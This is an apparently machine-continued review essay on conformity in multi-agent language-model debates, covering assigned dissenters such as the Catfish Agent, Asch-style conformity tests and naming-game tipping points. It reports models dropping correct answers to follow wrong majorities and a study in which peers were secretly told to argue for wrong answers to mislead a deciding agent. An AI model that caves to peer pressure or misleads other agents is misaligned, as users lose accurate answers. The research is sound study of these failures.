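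Giving the more faithful evaluators more weight didn't reliably preserve disagreement either. It lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, where the evaluators with the highest scores tended to favour the same option.

### Personas that give way in discussion

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) ran an early study of discussion between agents with personas, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave groups of five GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and asked them survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately, discussed the question with its group, and answered privately again. The study included only agents whose first answers matched their country's survey results, so every agent's answers fit its persona before the discussion.

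In one debate, only the Italian agent argued against Ukraine's admission to the European Union, citing corruption and the risk of conflict with Russia, but it then privately answered in favour. In the same debate, the Spanish agent began its message "As the French agent", although the group had no French member.

Telling agents to defend their views instead of collaborating made their personas less stable by two measures. Agents claimed the wrong nationality in 3.12% of debate messages, compared with 0.26% when they were asked to collaborate. The true rate in debates could be higher, because the search caught only messages that stated a nationality outright. After debates, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion, compared with 8.85% after collaboration.

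The first speaker sometimes changed its answer before anyone else had spoken, especially in groups whose private answers were more varied. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to peer pressure from the names of the other nationalities alone. However, private answers may vary more on questions where the model's answers are unstable anyway, and an agent asked such a question twice might change its answer without any peers. A control in which agents answered twice alone would have helped distinguish these explanations, and would also have helped with the unexplained private answers.

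Newer small models also struggled when Sela let evaluators respond to one another. In the first design, each evaluator read summaries of all the others' criticisms and could reconsider. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had originally chosen. In the second, evaluators read only criticism from an agent with an opposing value, but even one counterargument made their votes unstable. Sela then had evaluators check their own reasoning without showing them anyone else's, and no vote changed in ten runs.

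Sela concludes that models of this size either fully keep or fully abandon their position, and cannot consider an objection and reject it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an agent that considers an objection and rejects it casts the same vote as one that ignores it. Sela also gives no rates for the two designs with peer criticism. Still, the failures were serious enough that the final system kept the evaluators apart.

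### Telling agents not to converge

If personas fade in discussion, a developer could add an instruction to stay independent. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tried this with agents that divided money among stocks and cash. Most experiments used GPT-5-mini, with roles such as an economist who studies the wider economy, a risk manager and a technical analyst who looks for patterns in prices. The agents proposed portfolios, criticised one another's and revised their own.

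The roles by themselves had little effect on results. Over 35 historical scenarios, one agent working alone had an average Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 1.00, and the average portfolio of three agents with short role prompts had 0.99. Much longer prompts, with detailed rules for reasoning and staying within a role, raised this to 1.07. But the researchers didn't give the longer rules to the agent working alone, so the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than more distinct roles.

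The agents' portfolios became more similar through discussion. In a debate among four agents, cash holdings started between 10% and 50% and ended between 55% and 61% after five rounds. Disagreement fell most at the first revision. The agents still ended up with similar, cash-heavy portfolios when given strongly worded prompts against convergence. These long debates covered very few scenarios, and a large cash holding isn't necessarily a mistake, so the results are better evidence of convergence than of harm.

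Huang and colleagues compared how much the agents' portfolios differed before and after each revision. If the difference had fallen by more than a fifth, the agents had to revise again under new instructions. Gentle reminders to stay independent had no measurable effect. But in 35 scenarios with two agents, the economist and the technical analyst, a rule that no agent could change its portfolio by more than 10% raised the average Sharpe ratio from 0.50 to 0.64. The analyst had tended to adopt the economist's position, and the researchers think the rule helped by preserving the analyst's separate judgement.

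The improvement may not be dependable. The researchers tested several interventions and measures, and the *p*-value of 0.028 for this result doesn't account for the others. When they added a risk manager as a third agent, the intervention was used in 97% of debates, but the gain shrank to 0.04 and could easily have been chance. Across 455 runs in the wider study, the debating agents beat an equal split among the available stocks only a third of the time.

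## Agents told to disagree

Gentle reminders to stay independent didn't work on Huang and colleagues' trading agents. A developer can instead assign one agent to disagree, so that the group always hears an objection. The idea comes from human committees, where psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate helps as much as someone who really disagrees.

### Acted and real dissent between people

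*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissent with three kinds of acted dissent. According to a first-person account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed the same scripted objections in every group. In some groups she simply disagreed. In the others she had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either knew that she believed the script, knew that she didn't, or didn't know whether she did.

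Afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Real dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one known to believe her own arguments.

An earlier experiment suggests that acted dissent can backfire. Participants had to set compensation for an injured person, and all of them favoured a low sum. They considered both sides when someone who seemed sincere argued for a high sum, but mostly thought of more reasons for the low sum when a devil's advocate used the same words. According to the account, this is because nobody can change the mind of a person playing a part, so people engage with that person differently.

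In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that a devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with a losing investment, but the members of these groups already disagreed.

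These findings may not apply to language models. Nemeth and colleagues kept the words identical, so the difference came from what the listeners knew about the speaker. Agents in a debate read F's messages but not F's prompt, so they may not know that F was told to disagree. But F's words will probably differ depending on whether it holds a different answer or was told to disagree. An agent that has worked out £75 can show its steps, while an agent that must attack whichever answer is leading may have only vague doubts. A developer could separate the two effects by giving the group the same objection twice, once with a note that its writer was assigned to disagree and once without.

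### What the dissenter's prompt has to settle

An assigned dissenter such as F has to read at least part of the conversation before it speaks, because it can't challenge the prevailing answer without seeing it. If F sees only the answer, "£80", it has to redo the sum to find the mistake. If it also sees C's claim that the two percentages cancel, it can object that the cut applies to £100, not £80, but it may also find C's claim convincing.

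The developer also has to decide whether F objects in every round, at fixed intervals, or only when the others seem to agree too easily. Objecting in every round is simple, but on easy questions F will mostly object to correct answers.

Whoever writes F's instructions also has to decide whether F must offer an alternative answer. If F only asks the others to check the second percentage, they have to find the correct answer, £75, themselves, whereas naming it gives them something to switch to. But if the group has already settled on £75, an F that must name a different answer has to name a wrong one.

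An agent told to disagree may or may not be allowed to concede. If it can't concede, it will object however good the replies are, so its persistence is no evidence that the group is wrong. If it can, its failure to find a flaw is some evidence that the answer is right. But it may concede too soon, and opposing roles tend to fade over long dialogues anyway.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design in which every debating agent is told to disagree. The design was meant to address what the paper calls degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. The agents argue "tit for tat" in front of a judge that manages the debate and settles on a final answer. The design worked well only when the level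 of opposition was modest and the debate could stop early.

### The Catfish Agent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a more selective dissenter, the Catfish Agent, for teams of agents that answer medical questions. The name comes from a story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them alive by keeping them moving. The dissenter is meant to prevent silent agreement, in which agents reach a final answer without discussing, criticising or checking it.

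The researchers measured silent agreement in their own system and in two existing ones, MedAgents and MDAgents, using hard questions from the medical collections MedQA and PubMedQA.

| System | Questions | Silent agreement, all questions | Silent agreement, questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MedAgents | PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents | MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% |
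| MDAgents | PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| With the Catfish Agent | MedQA | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| With the Catfish Agent | PubMedQA | 11.0% | 14.3% |

Silence was almost as common on all questions as on the ones the older systems got wrong, although Wang and colleagues attribute most of those systems' failures to it. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how much likelier a silent question was to be wrong than an average question. On MedQA, the ratio is 1.12 for MDAgents and 0.97 for MedAgents, so silent questions in MedAgents were slightly less likely than average to be wrong. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant links between silence and failure in both systems, which is hard to reconcile with the MedAgents figure.

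A coordinating agent, the Moderator, first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the Moderator drafts an answer by itself, and the Catfish Agent comments only if it finds a meaningful problem.

In an intermediate case, the Moderator recruits several expert agents and gives the Catfish Agent its own medical specialty. The experts answer separately and then discuss the case over several rounds. The Catfish Agent doesn't give an initial answer. It looks for contradictions, missed diagnoses and weak reasoning, and the experts it challenges can keep or revise their answers. The discussion ends if the group has settled and two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement.

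Advanced cases go through several teams, each passing its report to the next. In these cases, the Catfish Agent can choose its own specialty, and the team has to respond to its challenges. In a case about kidney disease, it challenged one team as a nephrologist and chose not to intervene with the next.

How strongly the Catfish Agent challenges the group depends on how the group is converging. If agents are moving toward agreement on little evidence, it asks a gentle question. If they have reached a poorly supported conclusion, it questions specific assumptions. It openly disputes the group's reasoning only when the agents have agreed quickly and uncritically. It can suggest another answer, but the Moderator makes the final decision.

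Two basic cases show how this can turn out. In one, a woman 28 weeks pregnant had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, and the Moderator chose a CT scan. The Catfish Agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus and suggested another kind of scan. The Moderator switched, and the benchmark counted the new answer as correct. In the other, the question was which option an article did not list as a benefit of saunas. The Moderator picked an increase in the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, because the article said this doesn't change. The Catfish Agent replied that the article didn't mention another option at all. The Moderator kept its answer, and the benchmark counted it as wrong, although the Moderator's reason was sensible.

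Wang and colleagues tested the system on the hard questions from nine medical question sets. These are the averages over the nine sets when every method used GPT-4o:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| MDAgents | 16.1% |
| One direct answer | 18.0% |
| MedAgents | 20.0% |
| Vote among repeated step-by-step answers | 25.3% |
| AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of model calls | 28.9% |
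| Team with the Catfish Agent | 32.8% |

With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the team averaged 45.2%, compared with 28.0% for o3-mini alone. The 12.7-point gain that Wang and colleagues emphasise is over DeepSeek-R1, a different model. The vote in the table is the closest to a matched-budget control, but there is no evidence that it used as many model calls as the team. On three sets of 50 questions about medical images, the team averaged 47.3% and MDAgents 42.0%.

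These comparisons test the whole system, and the Catfish Agent is only one part of it. To isolate its contribution, Wang and colleagues removed or changed it on MedQA with GPT-4o:

| Version | Accuracy, all cases | Silent intermediate cases | Correct when agents did respond, intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Challenges the Moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
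| Challenges the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Challenges both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Challenges both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The rise from 36% to 50% is the best evidence that the dissenter itself helps. Challenging the team seems to matter more than challenging the Moderator alone. The evidence for adjusting the tone is much weaker, because the difference between 16 of 29 and 15 of 33 is too small, in samples this size, to distinguish from chance. The fall in silence isn't separate evidence of better reasoning, since a challenge is a request for a response.

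Wang and colleagues didn't test a version that replaced the Catfish Agent's message with a plain request to check the answer again, so some of the gain may come from rechecking rather than from the objection. They also don't report how many right answers the Catfish Agent turned into wrong ones.

### Permission to disagree

A developer could instead make all the agents more or less willing to disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts ranging from most to least agreeable. The "peacemaker" at one end is told to please the other agents, even if that means being less accurate. The "troublemaker" at the other end is told to be accurate and honest even if that means disagreeing, but it isn't told to oppose anyone.

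The researchers tried the prompts on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in debates of five rounds. For pairs of agents on common-sense questions, they tested every combination of prompts, including no special prompt:

| Pair | No special prompts | Worst combination | Best combination | Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

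Two peacemakers were the worst combination when both agents were Qwen. Even the best combination in each row did worse than Qwen answering alone. The best combinations beat ordinary debate by about a point at most, and the best of the mixed pair's 81 combinations would probably score a little higher by luck. The prompts mattered more on a harder set of exam questions, where the best and worst combinations for Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart.

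Yao and colleagues also measured "disagreement collapse", the share of debates starting with a disagreement and at least one correct agent that didn't end with every agent correct. The rate was 80.4% in ordinary debates between Qwen and Llama on common-sense questions. The worst combinations of agents usually included very agreeable ones and had higher rates of collapse. The measure also counts debates in which a correct agent refuses to give in and the disagreement continues, so it doesn't measure only early consensus.

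The paper recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents resist persuasion and others remain open to it. A trio of one Llama and two Qwens did best with such a mix on common-sense questions, but the pair of Qwen and Llama did best when both were troublemakers. The case for mixing is therefore weak, though the case against making every agent a peacemaker is stronger.

Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect. Agents were least likely to echo one another in the first round, which suggests that a dissenter should speak early.

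### When a dissenter does more harm than good

An assigned dissenter will correct some wrong majorities and spoil some right ones. Let *w* be the share of questions on which the majority starts wrong, *a* the chance that the dissenter corrects a wrong majority, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

*change in accuracy* = *wa* − (1 − *w*)*b*

The dissenter breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens at

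*w* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F corrects 30% of wrong majorities and spoils 10% of right ones. The break-even rate is 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. Over 1,000 questions:

| Majorities wrong at the start | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| 250 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 400 | 120 | 60 | +60 |

F is three times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to spoil a right one, but it still does more harm than good if the majority is wrong less than a quarter of the time. The ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed would have started with a wrong majority on about 154 questions in 1,000. F would correct about 46 of those majorities and spoil about 85 right ones.

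A dissenter that argues without knowing the answer does much worse. Suppose a question has five options, F picks one of the other four at random, and the group adopts F's choice 20% of the time whether or not it is right. If the group starts right, F makes the answer wrong 20% of the time. If the group starts wrong, only one in four of F's suggestions is right, so F corrects the answer 5% of the time. The break-even rate is now 20/(5 + 20), or 80%, which is the error rate of random guessing among five options. An assigned dissenter is therefore useful only if it can find better alternatives than chance would, or if the other agents can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

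The Catfish Agent was tested on questions chosen to be hard, so its gains may not carry over to easier ones. Without it, the team got 64% of MedQA questions wrong, and adding it raised accuracy by 14 points. The published scores are consistent with the agent correcting about 22% of the wrong answers and making none of the right answers wrong, or with it correcting about 33% and making 20% of the right answers wrong. On an easier test, where the team starts out right 80% of the time, the first pair of rates would raise accuracy by about 4 points, while the second would lower it by about 9.

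It would help if F spoke only when the group is likely to be wrong, since that raises *w* for the questions on which F intervenes. Silent agreement doesn't look like a good enough signal of error. The highest ratio in the silence figures is 1.30, for the team with the Catfish Agent on PubMedQA. At that ratio, a group that is wrong on 15% of all questions would be wrong on about 20% of those with silent agreement, which is still below the 25% that F needs.

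The calculation doesn't apply to contested questions, where a dissenter that raises a consideration the others missed may be worth having even if the vote stays the same.

### Language-model dissenters among people

Some researchers have added a language model to a human group as devil's advocate. In the largest of these experiments, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people chose among three job candidates. Each person held some private facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups agreed on the best candidate. With GPT-5 as facilitator, 56.5% did, although GPT-5 wasn't told who the best candidate was. GPT-5 also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so the study doesn't show how much playing devil's advocate contributed. The groups with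 a facilitator also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement, so the intervention as a whole didn't make them less likely to converge.

Smaller studies have looked at how people feel about the discussion. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o post a counterargument about every eight messages in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. People were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, but didn't feel significantly safer about speaking up. In a follow-up with 24 groups, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the junior member could send objections privately to the system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members took part more but felt less safe.

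These results don't carry over directly to groups of models. The people choosing a job candidate had different facts, so almost anything that got them to share more could help. Copies of one model that read the same question usually have no private facts to share. The closest equivalent would be a team of agents that had each read different documents. The junior members also had a reason to keep quiet, because the seniors could decide whether they got a bonus. C, D and E had no such reason when they wrote £80, and a dissenter that makes it easier to speak up wouldn't correct their arithmetic.

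## How many dissenters it takes to move a wrong majority

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. The answer was obvious, but each participant first heard seven to nine people, all working for Asch, name the same wrong line. Participants gave that wrong answer on about 32% of such trials. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer instead, the rate fell to about 5.5%. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount these results and test whether language models react the same way. If they did, a developer could add F alone to the coat debate and expect a large difference.

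Asch's participants could see the right line for themselves, so the ally only had to help them stick to what they saw. In the coat debate, B is in the same position, because it worked out £75 before reading three answers of £80. C, D and E made the mistake themselves, so F has to talk them out of it. An ally might help B keep its answer without changing anyone else's. Most experiments on conformity study agents in B's position, so they are better evidence about whether F can stop a wrong majority from growing than about whether F can overturn one.

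### One right answer among seven

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine sets of questions, including logic puzzles, science exams and a version of Asch's line-comparison task with the lines drawn in text.

Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, below the answers of seven "participants". The researchers wrote these answers, each a single letter with no explanation. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched from its right answer to the majority's wrong one.

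The models conformed at an average rate of 13.3% when all seven participants were wrong and 14.1% when one of them was right, a difference that could easily be chance. Five of the 12 models conformed more often with this ally. All five had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest rise was 9.6 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B. The four largest models conformed less with an ally, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

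The researchers then added more allies, each replacing one of the wrong participants:

| Right answers among the seven | Conformity, two small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Conformity, six medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Conformity, four large models (27 to 72 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
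| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Small and medium models kept following the wrong answer until the agents giving it were nearly outnumbered. Large models seldom followed it to begin with, and became less likely to with each added ally.

A developer gains little from dissenters that work only in those numbers, because once four of seven agents have the right answer, a plain vote picks it without discussion. For the smaller models, allies were most reliable when the right answer already had such a majority.

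Each model also conformed most on the kinds of question that the other models found hardest. A group is most likely to have a wrong majority on these questions, so an agent that starts out right is most likely to give up its answer where that answer would be most useful.

Other experiments have given mixed results. Soffer and colleagues cite one study of visual tasks in which even a small share of right answers reduced conformity, and another of multiple-choice questions in which a single ally increased conformity in most of the models tested. The effect of one ally seems to depend on the model and the task, and nobody has found a drop in conformity as dependable as the one in Asch's experiments.

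### Reasoning before answering

The results so far come from models told to reply with only a letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity to seven wrong participants fell by half, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Adding one ally who gave the right answer brought it to 6.0%, a further drop that again could be chance.

Reasoning also removed most of the harm an ally could do. With reasoning, no model's conformity rose by more than 1.2 points when one participant gave the right answer. In the small models, conformity fell more gradually as allies were added, from 14.3% with none to 5.5% with five, instead of dropping sharply once the wrong answer was nearly outnumbered.

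Agents in a debate normally write out their reasoning, so these lower figures probably better reflect how they behave. But *Easier to Mislead than to Correct* (2026), as Soffer and colleagues report it, found that models reasoning step by step were also less willing to accept a correct consensus. In the coat debate, step-by-step reasoning might keep B on £75 but also keep C from adopting it.

### When the dissenter looks like an outsider

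F usually comes with a label. A transcript may say which company's model wrote each message, or that one participant is a human reviewer. Soffer and colleagues tested three sets of labels by telling the model which group it belonged to and marking each participant as a member of that group or another. The groups were AI assistants and humans in one version, the model's own family and GPT models in another, and the meaningless "Group Blue" and "Group Green" in the third.

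The table averages over the three kinds of label. Without any labels or allies, the rates were 13.3% for models that gave only an answer and 6.7% for models that reasoned first.

| Wrong majority | How the model answered | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | Answer only | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | Answer only | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
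| Model's own group | Reasoning first | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group | Reasoning first | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

The top row resembles F's situation, in which most agents run on one model and the dissenter comes from elsewhere. When everyone in its own group disagreed with it, a model got 16.7% of the questions it could answer correctly alone wrong. This conformity rate rose to 21.4% when a member of the other group gave the right answer. The increase was similar for the meaningless colours (16.4% to 22.5%) and for model families (16.4% to 21.6%), and smaller for humans (17.4% to 20.0%).

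Soffer and colleagues conclude that the ally's group affected how the models responded to the majority, and that the models didn't treat the ally's answer simply as evidence. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference, whether that was the model's own group or the other one.

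A claim to authority mattered more than group membership. In another test, the researchers described some participants as safety-audited or safety-aligned and others as lacking that status. With no ally, models that had the credential conformed 23.5% of the time to a wrong majority that also had it. The rate rose to 35.8% when one participant gave the correct answer but lacked the credential. When the correct participant had the credential too, the rate was 20.6%, not clearly different from having no ally. A developer who introduces F to a team of certified experts as an untested newcomer may make it harder for F to sway them.

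These identities were only claims in the prompt; no GPT model took part in the test of model families, and the participants' answers were the same letters whatever the label. The finding therefore shows how models react to being told that a dissenter is different. A developer can avoid much of the problem by removing names and affiliations from the messages. Having the models reason before answering also removed the outsider's harmful effect (8.1% without an ally and 8.0% with one, in the third row of the table).

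Every test was a single exchange, so the participants never replied or changed their minds. Soffer and colleagues scripted the answers to control exactly what each model saw, and they point out that a model receives the same text whether a script or another model produced it. That is a fair defence of scripting, but it doesn't justify leaving out explanations. F's best chance of moving C is to show that the second 25% applies to £100, which it can't do by giving only a letter.

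### When the peers give reasons

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a decision after reading the answers and arguments of five peers running on the same model. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The questions covered social bias, difficult exam subjects and the choice of software tools.

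Most of the models largely maintained their accuracy with one or two misleading peers, but it collapsed with three. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, as its accuracy began to fall with the first misleading peer. Gemma 3 12B scored below 10% when all five peers were misleading.

Two honest peers out of five were usually too few to protect the deciding agent, and three were usually enough. This is close to the pattern for small and medium models in the experiment with bare letters, even though the peers here gave reasons. The match is only approximate because two honest peers didn't always give two right answers.

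The two studies got different results for reasoning. Ko and colleagues found that a model trained to reason was about as easy to mislead as the others, whereas step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in the experiment with scripted letters. Perhaps a model can work through a problem and ignore a bare letter but has more trouble dismissing a plausible argument, though neither study tested this.

Arguments from more capable models were more misleading, but in several tasks peers running on Qwen2.5-14B misled a deciding agent from the Qwen family more than peers running on GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments more persuasive when they resemble what they would have written themselves. This might also put F at a disadvantage, even with its name removed. But the persuaders in these tests all argued for wrong answers, so it is uncertain whether an outsider with a correct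 calculation would be held back in the same way.

### Dissenters with a bad record

Agents that talk for several rounds also learn how reliable their peers have been. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) included such a track record in BenchForm, a test with 3,299 multiple-choice questions about reasoning and language. In its "Trust" condition, a model sees six peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then all give the same wrong answer to the current one. Conformity here is the share of questions the model answered correctly alone but got wrong after seeing its peers' answers.

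The researchers then let some of the six peers disagree with the rest, using two models of similar size. Conformity generally increased with the size of the majority, which made more difference than the number of earlier rounds. They describe a particularly sharp change between five peers agreeing and all six agreeing, which resembles Asch's result.

The figures for this come from a "Doubt" condition, in which the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right at the end, and the model goes wrong by distrusting them. For Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. Because that majority has the right answer, the figures can't be used to estimate how many dissenters it takes to weaken a wrong one.

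Qwen2-72B's conformity, by contrast, rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers broke with the majority. Weng and colleagues label this result as Trust and suggest that a single dissenter can make conformity worse. The label may be wrong, because the starting figure of 30.0% matches their main result for Doubt, while their main result for Trust is 30.5%.

The experiment's design could also explain this result. In the Trust condition, the dissenting peers who gave the right answer at the end had been wrong in every earlier round, while the majority had been right. An agent that sees this has good reason to ignore the dissenters, and might even take their support for an answer as evidence against it. Qwen2-72B may have been judging its peers sensibly on the evidence it had.

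An assigned dissenter that objects in every round can easily build up a record of bad objections, which the other agents will have seen by the time a good group makes a mistake. Letting the dissenter speak only when it has found a specific error would protect its credibility, and so would starting each question in a fresh conversation. These are inferences from BenchForm's design, which didn't include a dissenter of this kind.

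Weng and colleagues also tried asking the model to double-check its answer, which a developer might do instead of adding a dissenter. In the Trust condition, this cut Llama 3 70B's conformity from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen tended to switch from its own answer to the majority's when double-checking.

### What moves the newest models

The models in these experiments are at least one generation old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their study shows how the influence of a unanimous group depends on its size and on what it proposes. It can't show whether an ally helps, because it didn't use dissenters or questions with right answers.

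Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. For example, in a sentence about the "______ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". The researchers then offered the model four words, two of which mattered for the comparison. The model chose 100 times by itself and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of those two words the model chose less often.

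When the group favoured a word that the model sometimes used itself, one participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Five participants were enough to produce most of the increase. Ten participants raised the share by 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, by 24 points for a word somewhat further away, and by zero for a word with a very different meaning.

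The rise varied widely between models. With ten participants, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on words the models sometimes used themselves.

The plausibility of the group's answer therefore mattered at least as much as the number of people giving it. A single participant could noticeably move a model towards a word it already favoured, but ten couldn't move it to a word it rated unsuitable. If the same holds for factual questions, a current model confident in £75 should be hard to talk into £80, and F would have its best chance with an agent already undecided between the two.

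That is far from certain, because a model can switch to another suitable adjective without making its answer worse, so it may just go along with everyone else. The participants also all agreed with one another, so we still don't know what these models do when one of six peers disagrees with the other five.

### From three agents to seven

Scripted tests fix the number of dissenters and measure how one model responds. Pitre and colleagues, whose four outcomes appear in the first section, instead tracked minorities of agents in real debates, where every agent could change its answer. They counted a "rescue" when the majority started wrong, some agents started right, and the group finished right. They counted a "suppression" when the group finished wrong after overriding the agents that had started right.

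| Agents | Rescue, share of all debates | Suppression, share of all debates | Rescues as a share of the two | Wrong majority corrected, share of all debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.87% | 11.37% | 41% | 19.50% |
| 5 | 4.11% | 14.67% | 22% | 22.19% |
| 7 | 2.50% | 17.70% | 12% | 22.06% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. A correct minority prevailed about four times in ten in groups of three, but only about one time in eight in groups of seven. A fall would be expected from the head count alone, because a correct minority in a group of three is usually one agent facing two, while a lone agent in a group of seven can face six. The published figures don't separate lone dissenters from minorities of two or three, although that comparison would be the most useful one for a developer deciding how many dissenters to add.

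Larger groups corrected wrong majorities about as often as small ones, even though correct minorities prevailed less often in larger groups. Larger groups must therefore have made more of their corrections in debates where no agent was right at the start. Some of these were probably the medical debates in which agents hadn't yet committed to an answer, since rescues made up only 0.38% of all debates on the medical dataset.

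The fall in rescues may not be entirely due to team size, because the larger teams also included different models. A typical team of three had two small models and one with 70 billion parameters. Larger teams added models such as Gemma 12B and GPT-OSS-120B. When Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same questions, going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce the failure rate, and it increased the suppression of correct minorities.

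A minority's chances also depended on the task. On HotpotQA, where agents have to combine facts from several documents, 45% of the cases in which a minority started right ended in a rescue. On the ethics dataset, where there is often nothing to look up, only 6% did. Evidence seems to have helped more than extra dissenters. In matched comparisons on HotpotQA and a similar dataset, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. A developer who can give F a source to quote should probably do that before adding a second F.

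### Agents that never change their answer

Minorities lose partly because their members give in. A committed agent never gives in, and repeats its position for as long as the conversation lasts. In the tally model from the section on copies, one committed agent would eventually persuade everyone else, although each exchange would move them less than the one before. In other models, committed agents change almost nothing when their number is below a threshold, but convert the whole group when it is slightly above.

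Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for the number of dissenters needed to move a majority. They used the naming game, a standard way to study how groups settle on a shared word. In each turn, two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a name from a list of letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few turns, including both picks and whether they matched. The prompt doesn't mention the wider population.

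Agents in this game soon all use the same name without being told to agree as a group. The researchers then started from a population that had already settled on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the "critical mass", the smallest share of committed agents that could make all the others switch names.

A simplified version of the game shows why there can be a sharp threshold. Suppose, as an invented rule, that each ordinary agent remembers what its last five partners said and uses the new name if at least three of them used it. If a random partner uses the new name with probability *p*, the chance that at least three out of five did is

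*f*(*p*) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If a share *c* of the population is committed, then once everyone has had five more conversations, the chance of meeting the new name becomes

*new p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*(*p*)

At first only the committed agents use the new name, so *p* = *c*. If they make up 10% of the population, *f*(0.10) is about 0.9%, so *p* rises to 10.8% and then levels off at about 11%, with about 1% of ordinary agents using the new name. If they make up 20%, the share of ordinary agents using the new name over the first five steps is 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%. The share passes half between the eighth and ninth steps and reaches about 99% after 11 steps. In a very large population, the tipping point is reached when committed agents make up about 17% of the population.

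The tipping point depends heavily on how easily an ordinary agent switches:

| Partners out of five who must use the new name before an agent does | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |

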